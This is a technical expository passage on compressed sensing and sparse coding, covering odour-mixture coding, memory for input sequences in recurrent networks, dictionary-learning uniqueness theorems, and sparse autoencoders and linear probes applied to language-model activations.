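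Bolding and Franks also tested how widely information about the odorants was spread across neurons. Using the responses of only ten neurons, they identified the odorant correctly more than half the time, whereas guessing among the six odorants would be right one time in six. In a very sparse code, a random set that small would usually contain no neurons that responded to the odorant. They conclude that the cortical code is "not especially sparse", although earlier studies had called it sparse.

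*Distinct information conveyed to the olfactory bulb by feedforward input* reports that signals returning from the cortex stayed about equally sparse as mixtures became more complex, whereas a list of components would normally grow with the mixture. These signals also distinguished complex mixtures better than the sensory neurons did. In *Mixture Coding and Segmentation in the Anterior Piriform Cortex*, Penker, Licht and colleagues (2020) found that a normalisation model explained cortical responses to mixtures well. In this model, the response to each component is scaled down when others are present.

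None of this contradicts the claim that receptor activity determines the components of a sparse odour, because compressed sensing requires that few odorants be present, not that few neurons be active. It does count against the idea that each cortical neuron represents one odorant.

### Learning an odour's value without listing its components

An animal may only need to know whether an odour signals food or danger, or how similar it is to a familiar one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues modelled this kind of judgement by randomly labelling simulated mixtures as attractive or aversive and training a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier did badly when given receptor activity, even though ℓ₁ minimisation could recover the components of many mixtures from the same activity.

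The classifier did much better on simulated Kenyon cells. Each cell received input from eight randomly chosen glomeruli, and about 15% of the cells responded to each mixture. Any 150 cells were enough to classify 230 mixtures of 25 components almost perfectly. Making the connections more orderly worsened performance when the receptors were noisy.

The simulated Kenyon cells showed no evidence of representing an odour's components directly. The result shows that a circuit can learn an odour's value without such a representation, but real flies may still have one. In Kadakia and Emonet's similar model, accuracy at this task fell towards chance as the number of odours became very large.

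### How many components people and animals can pick out

People can identify only three, or at best four, components of an odour mixture, even when they know the odorants and their names beforehand, and training does not raise this limit, as Drnovsek, Weitkamp and colleagues report in *Detection of odorants in odour mixtures among healthy people and patients* (2025). *The Averaging Effect of Odorant Mixing* gives the success rates in Laing and Francis's classic experiment as 55% for single odorants, 12% for pairs, 6% for three components and 3% for four.

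Detecting one known odorant in a mixture is easier. Drnovsek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which ten young adults could detect a familiar target among 12 odorants but not among 16. In their own study, they asked 90 healthy people to choose which jar contained a target. In the largest mixtures, of seven or eight odorants, about half the participants chose correctly every time when the target smelled of cloves, and 30% to 40% did when it smelled of roses. By guessing, about one person in nine would have scored perfectly in one version of the test, and one in eight in the other.

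Mice do this task well. Rokni, Hemmelder and colleagues (2014), in *An Olfactory Cocktail Party*, trained 13 mice to lick a spout when a mixture contained a target odorant. The mixtures had up to 14 odorants from a pool of 16, and most of the mixtures were new to the animal. The mice were right 94% of the time with one odorant and 85% with 14. Their mistakes depended on how much of the target's glomerular activity the other odorants covered, as expected if odorants are overlapping directions in a shared code. Coverage of up to about 70% had no effect, however, which suggests that the glomeruli carry redundant information about the target.

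These experiments use at most a few dozen odorants, and the animals have hundreds of receptor types, so the experiments do not test recovery with more variables than neurons. With 16 possible odorants, a linear decoder could in principle detect each one without assuming sparsity. *Reading out olfactory receptors* found that a linear decoder using about 15 glomeruli could match the performance of mice. For the same reason, a shortage of receptor types is unlikely to explain why people can't list four components of a mixture drawn from a small familiar set. Odorants blocking each other's receptors, attention and the difficulty of naming smells are all possible causes.

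Sometimes the components of an odor may not be the variables that matter. *Rabbit Neonates and Human Adults Perceive a Blending 6-Component Odor Mixture* (2013) describes a mixture of a strawberry-like and a caramel-like odorant that people perceived as pineapple. In *Experience-dependent evolution of odor mixture representations in piriform cortex* (2023), mice learned within a few days to distinguish a target mixture of three odorants from other combinations. A dictionary with a column for each molecule has no separate column for the pineapple odor, though recognising the combination may be more useful to an animal than identifying its parts.

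## Recurrent networks that remember more past inputs than they have neurons

The odorants in a smell reach the nose together, but in short-term memory the variables can be the values of a single input at successive moments, such as the sounds of a spoken phone number. Isolated neurons retain an input for only milliseconds, as Ganguli notes in *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, so remembering a sequence for seconds takes a recurrent network, in which neurons feed back to one another. An older theory holds that such a network settles into a stable pattern of activity for each stimulus, but a single stable pattern cannot store a sequence. A newer proposal is that the changing activity after each input holds information about recent inputs.

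### Each past moment as a variable

In the standard model, time advances in steps. At each step the d neurons receive their own previous activity through a table of connection weights W, and a new input s through a list of weights v:

y(n) = W y(n − 1) + v s(n)

Applying the same equation to y(n − 1), then to y(n − 2) and so on, gives

y(n) = v s(n) + Wv s(n − 1) + W²v s(n − 2) + …

This has the form y = Ax, where the variables in x are the past inputs. The direction of the input from j steps ago is Wʲv, the activity that remains j steps after a pulse of size 1, so the connections determine the dictionary.

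Suppose two neurons receive inputs along v = (1, 0) and W rotates the activation by 45 degrees at each step. The latest four inputs then lie at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. If at most one of them was nonzero, and the network was silent before them, the activation determines which one it was and how large. For example, (0, 3) means an input of 3 two steps ago. If two inputs may be nonzero, the same activation could also come from an input of 4.24 one step ago followed by −3 now.

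Older inputs cause more confusion. An input of 1 from four steps ago has turned by 180 degrees and looks like a current input of −1. If the activation also shrinks by a tenth at each step, an input from 20 steps ago contributes only 12% of its original strength. This shrinkage reduces the old input's interference with recent inputs but also makes it harder to recall.

### The limit for linear readouts

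White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, give a short proof of a limit that Herbert Jaeger had found earlier. Suppose that there is no noise and that the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Write aⱼ for the direction Wʲv and C for the sum of all the tables aⱼaⱼᵀ, which is the covariance of the neurons' activities. The best linear readout of the input from j steps ago has an R² of aⱼᵀC⁻¹aⱼ. Adding these scores over the whole past gives

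Σⱼ aⱼᵀC⁻¹aⱼ = trace(C⁻¹ Σⱼ aⱼaⱼᵀ) = trace(I) = d

No score can exceed 1, so linear readouts can recover d past inputs perfectly, or more imperfectly. This assumes C has an inverse. More generally, the total score is the number of linearly independent directions that the connections produce, according to *Memory of Recurrent Networks*. The rule also explains why, in the small codes with independent features, linear readouts scored 1/2 on each of two features in one neuron and 2/3 on each of three features in two neurons.

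A delay line reaches the limit. Its neurons form a chain in which each passes its activity to the next, so d neurons hold the latest d inputs.

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, used a different measure of memory that accounts for noise. For each past input, they divided the signal-to-noise ratio of its trace in the network's current state by the ratio at the moment of input, then added up the results. For a linear network, this total is also at most d.

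The proof by White and colleagues uses only the inputs' variances and correlations, so sparsity does not raise the limit for linear readouts. No decoder does better than a linear readout when the inputs are Gaussian, but a nonlinear decoder can when they are sparse.

### How sparse inputs pass the limit

In *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2010) kept the network linear but decoded its state by basis pursuit. Each input is nonzero with probability f, in which case it is +1 or −1. The connection matrix is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by a factor slightly below 1. The orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the activation without changing its length, and the factor makes old inputs fade.

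They measured memory length by how far back the decoder can go before its average squared error reaches half the error of always guessing zero. With the best rate of fading, memory length exceeds the number of neurons even when a tenth of the inputs are nonzero. For sparser inputs it grows roughly as

memory length ∝ d / (f log(1/f))

If a fraction f of inputs are nonzero, a history of T steps contains about fT nonzero inputs. By the usual compressed-sensing formula, recovering that history takes a number of neurons proportional to fT log(1/f). For a fixed number of neurons, reducing f from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the memory about five times as long.

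The best rate of fading depends on f. The network loses inputs early if they fade too fast, but old inputs interfere with recent ones if they fade too slowly. Rare inputs interfere less, so they can fade more slowly. Connections suited to rare inputs therefore work less well when inputs become frequent. Even at the best rate, recovery is not exact, because a finite number of neurons receives an endless stream of inputs.

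Orthogonal connections help because all patterns of activity fade at the same rate, so the response to a pulse keeps moving through all d dimensions. With independent Gaussian weights, many patterns fade quickly. The remaining activity soon occupies only a few dimensions, where the directions of different past inputs are hard to tell apart.

Ganguli and Sompolinsky calculated memory length for independent random directions that fade over time. Simulated orthogonal networks came close to these predictions, which they called an "intriguing puzzle" because the networks' directions were much more strongly correlated than independent random ones.

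### One hundred neurons and 480 time steps

Charles, Yap and Rozell (2013), in *Short Term Memory Capacity in Networks via the Restricted Isometry Property*, proved a guarantee for the actual network, including these correlations. They assume that the input history is a sum of at most k patterns from a known set of m perpendicular ones. The patterns could be single pulses or wavelets, which are short waves at different times and scales. For a history of m steps and an orthogonal network without fading, whose rotation speeds are random, the restricted isometry property holds with high probability if

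d ≥ C · k · μ² · log⁴ m

The constant C depends on the permitted distortion and the chance of failure. The number μ measures how closely the patterns resemble pure tones. It is 1 for single pulses and about √m for pure tones, for which the bound requires more neurons than time steps.

Pure tones are difficult because an orthogonal network works like a set of oscillators, each recording one frequency of the input history. A pulse contains all frequencies and so affects every oscillator, while a long pure tone mainly affects those near its frequency. In simulations with 1,000-step histories, Charles and colleagues recovered sparse sums of pulses or wavelets from far fewer than 1,000 neurons, but did much worse with sparse sums of cosines. The guarantee therefore depends both on the input being sparse and on which patterns it is sparse in, and the decoder has to know those patterns.

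In one demonstration, a network of 100 neurons received a sum of 24 randomly chosen wavelets over 480 steps, and there was no noise. Charles and colleagues recovered all 480 input values from the neurons' 100 final activities. If the 480 inputs were uncorrelated and had equal variance, linear readouts could reach an average R² of at most 100/480, or about 0.21.

With 24 active variables, this example was close to the limit. Donoho and Tanner's theory puts that limit at about 25 for most inputs, given 100 random directions and 480 variables. The proven guarantee is much weaker at this size. Multiplying 24 by log⁴ 480 gives about 35,000, so unless C is very small, the theorem requires far more than 480 neurons. The theorem describes how the number of neurons grows for long histories, but it doesn't explain why 100 were enough here.

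When input never ends, a network must let past inputs fade. Charles and colleagues show that the decoder should then recall a period of intermediate length, because inputs older than the period act as noise, but a longer period contains more unknowns. They tested this with 500 neurons, activity that shrank by 0.1% per step, and 8,000 inputs, of which 400 were nonzero. Recalling about 4,000 steps gave the smallest error. However, they measured the error on the faded inputs. After 4,000 steps an input has only 2% of its original strength, so even a large relative error in recalling it would add little to the total.

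Structure other than sparsity can also extend memory. Charles, Yin and Rozell (2016), in *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks*, prove similar results for many simultaneous input streams. The streams need not be sparse if they are all mixtures of a few underlying signals.

### Packing the probabilities of joint events

Pitkow (2012), in *Compressive neural representation of sparse, high-dimensional probabilities*, applied compressed sensing to a different kind of variable, the probability of each combination of several events. Ten events that may or may not occur have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. The list of probabilities is sparse if only a few combinations are likely.

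In Pitkow's model, one group of neurons switches at random between combinations, spending time on each in proportion to its probability. Each neuron in another group takes a random weighted sum of this activity and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 otherwise. Its average output is

yᵢ = Σ Aᵢ(c) p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of combination c, Aᵢ(c) is neuron i's output when c occurs, and the sum runs over all combinations. This is again y = Ax, with the probabilities as the variables. For n events and k likely combinations, the required number of neurons is of the order of k log(2ⁿ/k). With k fixed, it grows only in proportion to n, although the number of combinations doubles with each added event.

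The model needs a nonlinear output because a linear neuron's average output depends only on how often each event occurs, not on how often events occur together.

In one test, Pitkow took 1,000 samples from a distribution over ten on-or-off units and averaged the outputs of 50 neurons. Basis pursuit with a nonnegativity constraint accurately recovered the probabilities of the most likely combinations. With enough neurons, the remaining error came from the limited number of samples. This decoder minimises the sum of the probabilities, but that sum is 1 for every distribution, so minimising it cannot favour one distribution over another. In practice, its estimates summed to slightly less than 1, and it set the probabilities of the least likely combinations to zero.

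The simulations also set every neuron's threshold to zero. Reversing all ten units then reverses every output, so the contributions of a combination and its opposite cancel if the two are equally probable. Nonzero thresholds would avoid this. When sensory evidence is weak, many combinations remain plausible, so the probabilities are less sparse and a fixed group of neurons represents them less accurately.

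### Whether neurons could do the decoding

Ganguli and Sompolinsky say that they use ℓ₁ minimisation to measure what the network's state contains, and do not suggest that brains reconstruct the past this way. But neural circuits could perform the computation. Christopher Rozell and colleagues designed a circuit that does, and Charles and colleagues used it to decode the 480-step example.

The circuit has one unit for each variable. The activation excites each unit according to how well it matches that variable's direction. Units above a threshold become active and inhibit others in proportion to the overlap between their directions. In the odour code, with smoke's direction scaled to length 1, the activation (3, 3) excites lemon and mint by 3 each and smoke by 4.24. The overlap between smoke and each of the others is 0.71, so as smoke's output approaches 4.24, it inhibits lemon and mint by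 almost 3, silencing both. Smoke's final output is slightly below its true strength because of the threshold.

This answers the objection that neurons could not carry out the decoding, but decoding 480 variables takes 480 units, and a delay line with that many neurons could have stored the inputs directly. The compressed code saves neurons only in the memory network itself. That could still be useful for sending signals between distant brain areas, and Advani and colleagues cite proposals that random projections reduce the number of nerve fibres needed there. A later stage may also not need the whole input history. Charles and colleagues note that the restricted isometry property can guarantee good performance on tasks such as detection and classification when they are performed directly on the network's state.

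### Noise accumulates

A network that preserves old inputs also preserves old noise. Ganguli and colleagues showed that for a class of networks that includes all orthogonal ones, the signal-to-noise ratios of all past inputs add up to exactly the ratio at the moment of input, so the network can only divide that ratio among them. Dividing it evenly over 480 steps and keeping a ratio of 10 for each would require a ratio of 4,800 at the input. The total depends on the network and the noise but not on the distribution of inputs, so making the inputs sparse does not change it.

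Adding neurons does not necessarily lengthen a network's memory. For orthogonal networks with linear readouts, White and colleagues found that if each neuron's noise variance is a small fixed fraction ε of the input variance, the longest memory is about 1/(2.7ε) steps, however large the network. At ε = 0.01, that is about 37 steps. For memory to grow in proportion to the number of neurons, each neuron's noise variance has to shrink in inverse proportion to that number.

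Chain-like networks that amplify the signal as it travels can withstand more noise, and their total memory can reach d. But Ganguli and Sompolinsky found that purely feedforward networks lack the extra memory for sparse inputs. According to Ganguli, compressed sensing helps only at high signal-to-noise ratios.

Real neurons also have a limited range of activity, which lowers the maximum total to about √d. Ganguli's example of a network that reaches this limit has about 9,000 neurons in 135 layers. With 10 milliseconds per layer, it remembers 1.35 seconds of input.

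### Evidence from real circuits

No direct evidence shows that a brain area stores sequences this way. *A compressed sensing perspective of hippocampal function* (Petrantonakis and Poirazi, 2014) applies the theory to the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. It proposes that a sparse signal from one part, the dentate gyrus, corresponds to x, and that activity in another part, CA3, corresponds to the compressed y. The hypothesis is based on anatomy and earlier findings, and the paper does not test whether CA3 activity determines the sparse signal. It describes the idea that neural tissue can implement compressed sensing as "elusive".

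Exactly orthogonal connections seem unlikely in a brain, but memory may not require them. When White and colleagues removed neurons from simulated orthogonal networks, the remaining connections were no longer orthogonal, but the networks kept most of their capacity if the readouts were retrained. Charles and colleagues show that orthogonal networks can have sparse or modular connections, with modules as small as a pair of neurons.

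A more serious difficulty is that the theory assumes linear neurons, not spiking ones. Charles and colleagues cite work on densely connected random spiking networks in which memory length grew only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Simple models also fit recordings from working-memory circuits poorly. Ritter and Chadwick (2026) say that neither stable activity patterns nor feedforward sequences explain how the neural code in these circuits changes over time. Other kinds of recurrent network might explain it, but this finding is not evidence for compressed sensing.

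## Brain areas that must learn the code from the signals they receive

The decoders in the previous sections had a copy of the dictionary, but a brain area receiving signals from another has only those signals. Coulter, Hillar and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Compressed Sensing*, point out that only a fraction of the neurons in one cortical area send fibres to another, so the fibres cannot carry every neuron's activity separately. According to Isely, Hillar and Sommer (2010), in *Deciphering subsampled data*, chemical gradients guide the growing fibres only coarsely, and genes are unlikely to specify which fibre connects to which neuron. Both papers propose that the receiving area learns to decode the signals by finding sparse structure in them.

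In their model, the activity s of the sending area is a sum of a few patterns, s = Ψx, where the columns of Ψ are the patterns and x is sparse. The fibres carry random mixtures of this activity, y = Φs. Together these equations give

y = ΦΨx = Ax

This is the usual linear code, with d now the number of fibres. The receiving area has no access to Φ, Ψ or x.

### Learning through a bottleneck

The receiving area starts with a random dictionary B and repeats two steps for many activations y:

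1. Keep B fixed and find sparse values x̂ for which Bx̂ is close to y.
2. Keep x̂ fixed and add a small multiple of (y − Bx̂)x̂ᵀ to B.

The second step moves each active unit's column towards the part of y that Bx̂ misses, with larger moves for more active units. Isely and colleagues then rescale every column to length 1. Ordinary sparse-coding models of vision learn the same way, but from the full image instead of a compressed signal.

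In the odour code, for example, suppose one unit has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and smoke alone produces the activation (3, 3). If we ignore the small penalty on activity, the unit fits this activation best at a level of 4.2, which leaves a remainder of (−0.36, 0.48). Adding 0.05 × 4.2 times the remainder to the unit's direction and rescaling gives (0.72, 0.70), which is already close to smoke's direction of (0.71, 0.71).

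Coulter and colleagues compressed small patches of natural photographs from 144 pixels to 60 signals and trained 432 units on the result. The units' input weights looked noisy. The researchers then measured the units' receptive fields by correlating their responses with the original images. These receptive fields were smooth and resembled those of models trained on full images. Inhibition between the units accounts for the difference between their weights and their receptive fields. A second group of 432 units, which received only 60 random mixtures of the first group's activity, developed similar receptive fields.

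To check whether learned codes were correct, Isely and colleagues built 256-pixel images by adding eight patterns from a known set of 256, and compressed each image to 128 signals. For cosine patterns, 95.4% of the learned codes contained exactly the eight patterns in the image, and removing small values raised this to 100%. By Donoho and Tanner's theory, basis pursuit with a known random dictionary of this size would recover most inputs with up to about 49 active variables, far more than the eight used here. Without noise, the true dictionary was far more accurate than the learned one, but the two did about equally well over a wide range of noise levels.

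The biological evidence is indirect. Isely and colleagues argue that their model can explain an experiment in which researchers redirected fibres from the eyes of newborn animals to the auditory thalamus. Cells there and in the auditory cortex came to respond to visual input much as cells in the visual cortex do. This shows that the cortex can adapt to unfamiliar input, but not that the input was compressed or that the cortex decoded it by sparse coding. The paper does not test the model's more specific prediction that neurons with long-range fibres should fire less sparsely than neurons with only local connections.

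### What the signals leave open

Both A and x are unknown here, and for any invertible m × m table of numbers M,

Ax = (AM)(M⁻¹x)

The dictionary AM with the values M⁻¹x produces the same activations as A with x. This holds for every input, so more data cannot distinguish the two dictionaries.

Sparsity can rule out these alternatives. Suppose an alternative dictionary for the odour code replaces mint's direction (0, 1) with (1, 2). It can still reproduce every activation. But mint alone at 2 produces (0, 2), and the alternative dictionary needs two active variables to reproduce that, such as the new one at 1 and lemon at −1. The alternative is therefore wrong if at most one odour is ever present.

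Hillar and Sommer (2011) show in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that, for k below m, the only invertible tables M that keep every k-sparse x k-sparse are those that reorder and rescale the variables. Sparsity cannot rule these out. For example, doubling a column and halving its variable changes neither the activation nor the number of active variables. The receiving area can learn that the same variable is active on two occasions, and twice as strong on the second, but it cannot learn from the signals that this variable is the amount of lemon.

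The receiving area also cannot separate A into the fibre mixture Φ and the original patterns Ψ. To show that the learned variables corresponded to image patterns, Isely and colleagues compared them with 10,000 uncompressed images, which the receiving area would never have.

### When sparse data fix the dictionary

If only one variable is active at a time, one activation of each variable is enough to determine A up to the order and scale of its columns. Each activation produces a multiple of one column of A, and a rival dictionary must represent it as a multiple of one of its own columns. The spark condition ensures that no two columns of A are parallel, so no two can match the same rival column. If both dictionaries have m columns, the columns must therefore match one to one. For example, the activations (2, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 3) are enough to determine the odour code.

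For larger k, Hillar and Sommer's theorem has three conditions:

- Every 2k columns of A are linearly independent.
- Every input in the sample is k-sparse.
- Every possible set of k variables occurs often enough, with values varied enough that any k of the inputs with that support are linearly independent.

Any dictionary with m columns that reproduces the whole sample from k-sparse values then has the same columns as A and the same values, both up to order and scale. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) had proved a theorem of this kind in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, but they also required the alternative dictionary to satisfy the spark condition and its values to be suitably varied. Hillar and Sommer removed these extra requirements. This matters for a learning circuit because nothing guarantees that a dictionary it learns satisfies the spark condition, and checking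 the condition is NP-hard.

The proof is easiest to follow for k = 2. When only variables 1 and 2 are active, the activations lie in the plane spanned by a₁ and a₂. Another dictionary that fits the same data must represent each of these activations with two of its own columns. It has finitely many pairs of columns, so with enough samples, two linearly independent activations from the plane must use the same pair. That pair then spans the same plane as a₁ and a₂. The same argument applies to every pair of A's columns, and different pairs span different planes. Since both dictionaries have the same number of pairs, their pairs span the same set of planes.

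If two rival pairs share a column, their planes meet along that column. Each plane is also spanned by a pair of A's columns. Since any four columns of A are independent, two such planes meet in a line only if their pairs share a column, which lies along that line. Every rival column is therefore parallel to a column of A. For larger k, the proof uses k-dimensional spaces instead of planes and reduces the dimension by one at each step.

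The sample sizes depend on the number of possible supports, C(m, k), which is 1,140 for m = 20 variables with k = 3 active at a time. Hillar and Sommer construct a set of k · C(m, k)² inputs, here about 3.9 million, that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition. For a given dictionary, k + 1 random inputs from each support, 4,560 in total, are enough with probability 1. If the supports also occur at random, they estimate that 456,000 inputs give a 99% chance of success.

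These numbers soon become impractical. In the test by Isely and colleagues, with eight active patterns out of 256, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible supports, and nine inputs for each would make almost 4 × 10¹⁵. Learning succeeded with far fewer, and Hillar and Sommer say that how far the bounds can be lowered is an open problem. The theorem guarantees that a dictionary that fits the data is the right one, but not that a learning rule will find such a dictionary.

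### Variables that always occur together

Not every combination has to occur, but some are indispensable. Suppose that a tree adds (1, 0) to the signals in two fibres and a sidewalk adds (0, 1), and that the two always occur together in varying amounts. A tree at 3 and a sidewalk at 1 produce (3, 1). Another dictionary, with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), explains the same signal with the values 2 and 1. Both explanations have two active variables, and the same is true for nearly every other mixture. Any two independent directions in the plane would explain the signals equally well.

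Requiring nonnegative values rules out some alternative sets of directions, but not all. For example, the directions (2, −1) and (−1, 2) can reproduce every nonnegative mixture of tree and sidewalk with nonnegative values. If the tree and the sidewalk always occur in the same proportion, a single direction is enough, and the sparsest explanation combines them into one variable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstructing the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

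The problem remains if the dependence goes only one way. A text that mentions a dog also mentions an animal, though many texts mention animals without dogs. Write a for the animal direction and b for the dog direction, with values u and v. Then

ua + vb = (u − v)a + v(a + b)

so a dictionary with a + b in place of b fits every text without using more active variables. When u and v are equal, it uses one fewer. A learner that favours sparsity will then prefer a column that combines dog and animal, and the separate animal variable will read zero on texts about dogs.

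*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives a condition that excludes both cases. For each variable, the supports that contain it must have no other variable in common. The theorem also assumes that every variable belongs to the same number of supports in the sample, that the columns in any two of these supports are linearly independent, and that each support occurs often enough. The dictionary is then unique up to the order and scale of its columns, and small noise causes errors at most proportional to the noise.

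Far fewer supports are now enough. If the m variables are arranged in a circle, the m runs of k neighbours satisfy the condition. With 20 variables and three active, this requires 20 supports instead of 1,140, and 45,620 samples instead of 3.9 million. With 100 variables and ten active, the variables can be arranged in a square grid, and its ten rows and ten columns are enough supports. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, and the paper leaves open which of them are necessary.

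A dictionary that violates the spark condition can also be learnable, as one of their examples shows. Five neurons carry six variables. Variables 1 to 5 each affect only the neuron with the same number, and variable 6 has the direction (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). The variables are arranged in a circle from 1 to 6, and only neighbouring pairs are ever active together. These pairs are enough to determine the dictionary, and every variable is determinate as long as no other pairs occur. But variables 1 and 3 at strength 1 produce (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and so does variable 6 at 1 with variable 5 at −1. A decoder limited to neighbouring pairs would therefore report 5 and 6 even when 1 and 3 were active. If any pair can be active, these four variables are no longer determinate.

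### When the number of variables is unknown

Learning also requires some limit on the number of columns. Without a limit, a dictionary could have a separate column for every activation in the sample and explain each with a single active variable. If the limit is moderately too high, learning can still recover most of the original columns. In the grid example with 100 variables, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem guarantees that a dictionary of 110 columns that fits the samples contains at least 90 of the original ones, given enough samples.

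*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result for an unknown number of features. It assumes nonnegative values, a fixed limit on the number of active features and nearly perpendicular directions. Any other dictionary that meets these conditions and fits the data has approximately the same directions, except that it may split one feature into several columns. The theorem also requires that features rarely occur together, so for any pair, the share of one feature's occurrences in which the other is also present must be well below 1/√m.

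In a simulation with 256 features and 48 neurons, a training method recovered far fewer of the features as this share approached 1/√256, or about 6%. For ten million features, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.03%, and many features of language occur together far more often than that. Garfinkle and Hillar's condition is much weaker, requiring only that, for any two variables, each sometimes occurs without the other. Data can therefore determine a dictionary in principle even when a practical method is unlikely to learn it.

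### The position of someone studying a trained network

A researcher who records the activations of a trained network or the activity of a brain is in much the same position as the receiving area. Hillar and Sommer describe a study that extracted sparse components from recordings in the hippocampus of moving rats, where each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many neurons. Each component was active in a particular part of the rat's environment, and together the components covered the whole environment.

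Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue in three steps that researchers can recover a trained network's variables:

1. Training makes the activations a linear function of the variables that generated the data.
2. Sparse coding recovers the variables from this linear mixture, up to order and scale.
3. Measures of interpretability test whether the recovered variables are the right ones, since nobody can observe the true ones directly.

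The claim that the activations are linear in the variables is surprising, because both the process that produces an image and the network that processes it are nonlinear. The claim rests on a theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues about networks that classify inputs perfectly, as judged by the standard training measure, when the data come from a particular kind of generating process. To illustrate the claim, Klindt and colleagues added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. In further examples, adding activations gave the same result, but adding raw pixels did not.

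However, Reizinger's theorem assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are variables, and that the variables' values lie on a sphere and are typically dense. Sparse coding is meant for sparse variables that outnumber the dimensions. Because of this mismatch, which Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the steps do not yet form a single proof. A sum of directions also loses information about which properties belong together. The directions for blue, triangle, red and square have the same sum whether the triangle is blue or red.

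Klindt and colleagues rely on the compressed-sensing bound of order k log(m/k) neurons and on Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem to recover sparse variables from a linear mixture. The bound assumes a known dictionary, and the theorem assumes samples that a real network may not provide. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore proves a version of the theorem that depends on the inputs a network actually receives. It applies to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned directions. For any two typical inputs, the dictionary columns of all the variables active in either one must nearly preserve lengths, and the active variables must vary enough across inputs that no two always occur together. Two autoencoders that meet these conditions and reconstruct the activations accurately must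 have nearly the same dictionary and values.

Experiments by Nelson and colleagues show that much also depends on the decoder. They generated activations of 768 neurons from 4,096 random directions, with 40 active at a time. Two standard autoencoders trained on the same data agreed on only 11% of the variables that either one reported as active. Agreement rose to 99.7% when the design allowed negative values, penalized overlapping directions and decoded in several steps. The same design reached only 38% on activations of the small language model Pythia-160M. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to the difficulty of training.

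Agreement between two runs is necessary but not sufficient for finding a network's true variables, because both runs could merge the same two variables. Shi and colleagues also stress that accurate reconstruction is not enough to choose between different explanations of the same activations. Klindt and colleagues therefore turn to interpretability, assuming that a true variable is easier for people to understand than a mixture of several. In one study they review, people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary word vectors and 71% when they came from sparse codes.

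The improvement suggests that sparse coding finds more meaningful directions, but a meaningful direction may not be one of the original variables. For example, a column that combines dog and animal would be easy to understand. Judgments of meaning also depend on context, as Klindt and colleagues show with the words "apple", "orange" and "android". "Android" is the odd one out if the context is fruit, and "orange" is if the context is operating systems.

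Unlike a receiving brain area, a researcher can choose the network's inputs. The researcher can use a text that describes a tree without a sidewalk, even if the two nearly always occur together in ordinary writing. Shi and colleagues cite a related theorem showing that, for one class of functions, an algorithm that can choose its inputs can identify more directions than there are dimensions. But no text can mention a dog without mentioning an animal, so for such pairs even a free choice of inputs does not determine the dog direction unless the researcher makes a further assumption.

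## Language-model layers read by one fixed linear map

A researcher can spend hours decoding one activation, but the next layer of a language model has only one step. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and applies a simple function such as the ReLU, using the same weights for every text. For a neuron to respond only to French text, its weighted sum has to be higher for every French text than for any other text, whatever else the texts contain. A layer's activations may not meet this condition even if sparse optimisation could decode them.

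### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models store features linearly. Garg and colleagues split it into two claims. Linear representation is the equation y = Ax. Linear accessibility says that each feature also has a probe, a fixed list of weights bᵢ, that reads the feature's value to within ε on every admissible input:

|bᵢ · y − xᵢ| < ε

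Researchers rely on the first claim when they steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, and on the second when they detect a feature with a linear probe. Elhage and colleagues treated the second claim as a consequence of the first.

A feature's probe can differ from its direction. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). These directions overlap, but the probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) read both features exactly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. With more features than neurons, the probes cannot all be exactly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but they can be nearly perpendicular.

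This requirement leaves the directions a lot of freedom. In one construction, Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular directions and use each one as its own probe. They then add a multiple of one shared vector to every direction and a multiple of another to every probe. If the multiple is 3, any two features' directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while each probe has a similarity of only about 0.1 to its own feature's direction. With enough neurons, the probes still work, so similar directions do not prove that a linear reader confuses two features. The freedom disappears if all directions and probes must have lengths close to 1.

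### Neurons needed to read every sparse input

Garg and colleagues require an error below ε on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. They prove that order k² log m neurons are enough for m features, and that linear reading requires at least order (k²/log k) · log(m/k). The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the neurons required, but only about doubles them for sparse optimisation, which needs order k log(m/k).

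The proof that k² log m neurons are enough uses each feature's direction as its probe. If the directions have length 1, the probe for feature i returns

xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ)

The sum is the interference. It has at most k nonzero terms, so it stays below ε if every overlap aᵢ · aⱼ is smaller than ε/k in absolute value. Random directions achieve this. When every entry is 1/√d or −1/√d at random, the probability that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so all the overlaps are below μ with probability at least 1 − δ if

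d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

Setting μ = ε/k gives the factor k².

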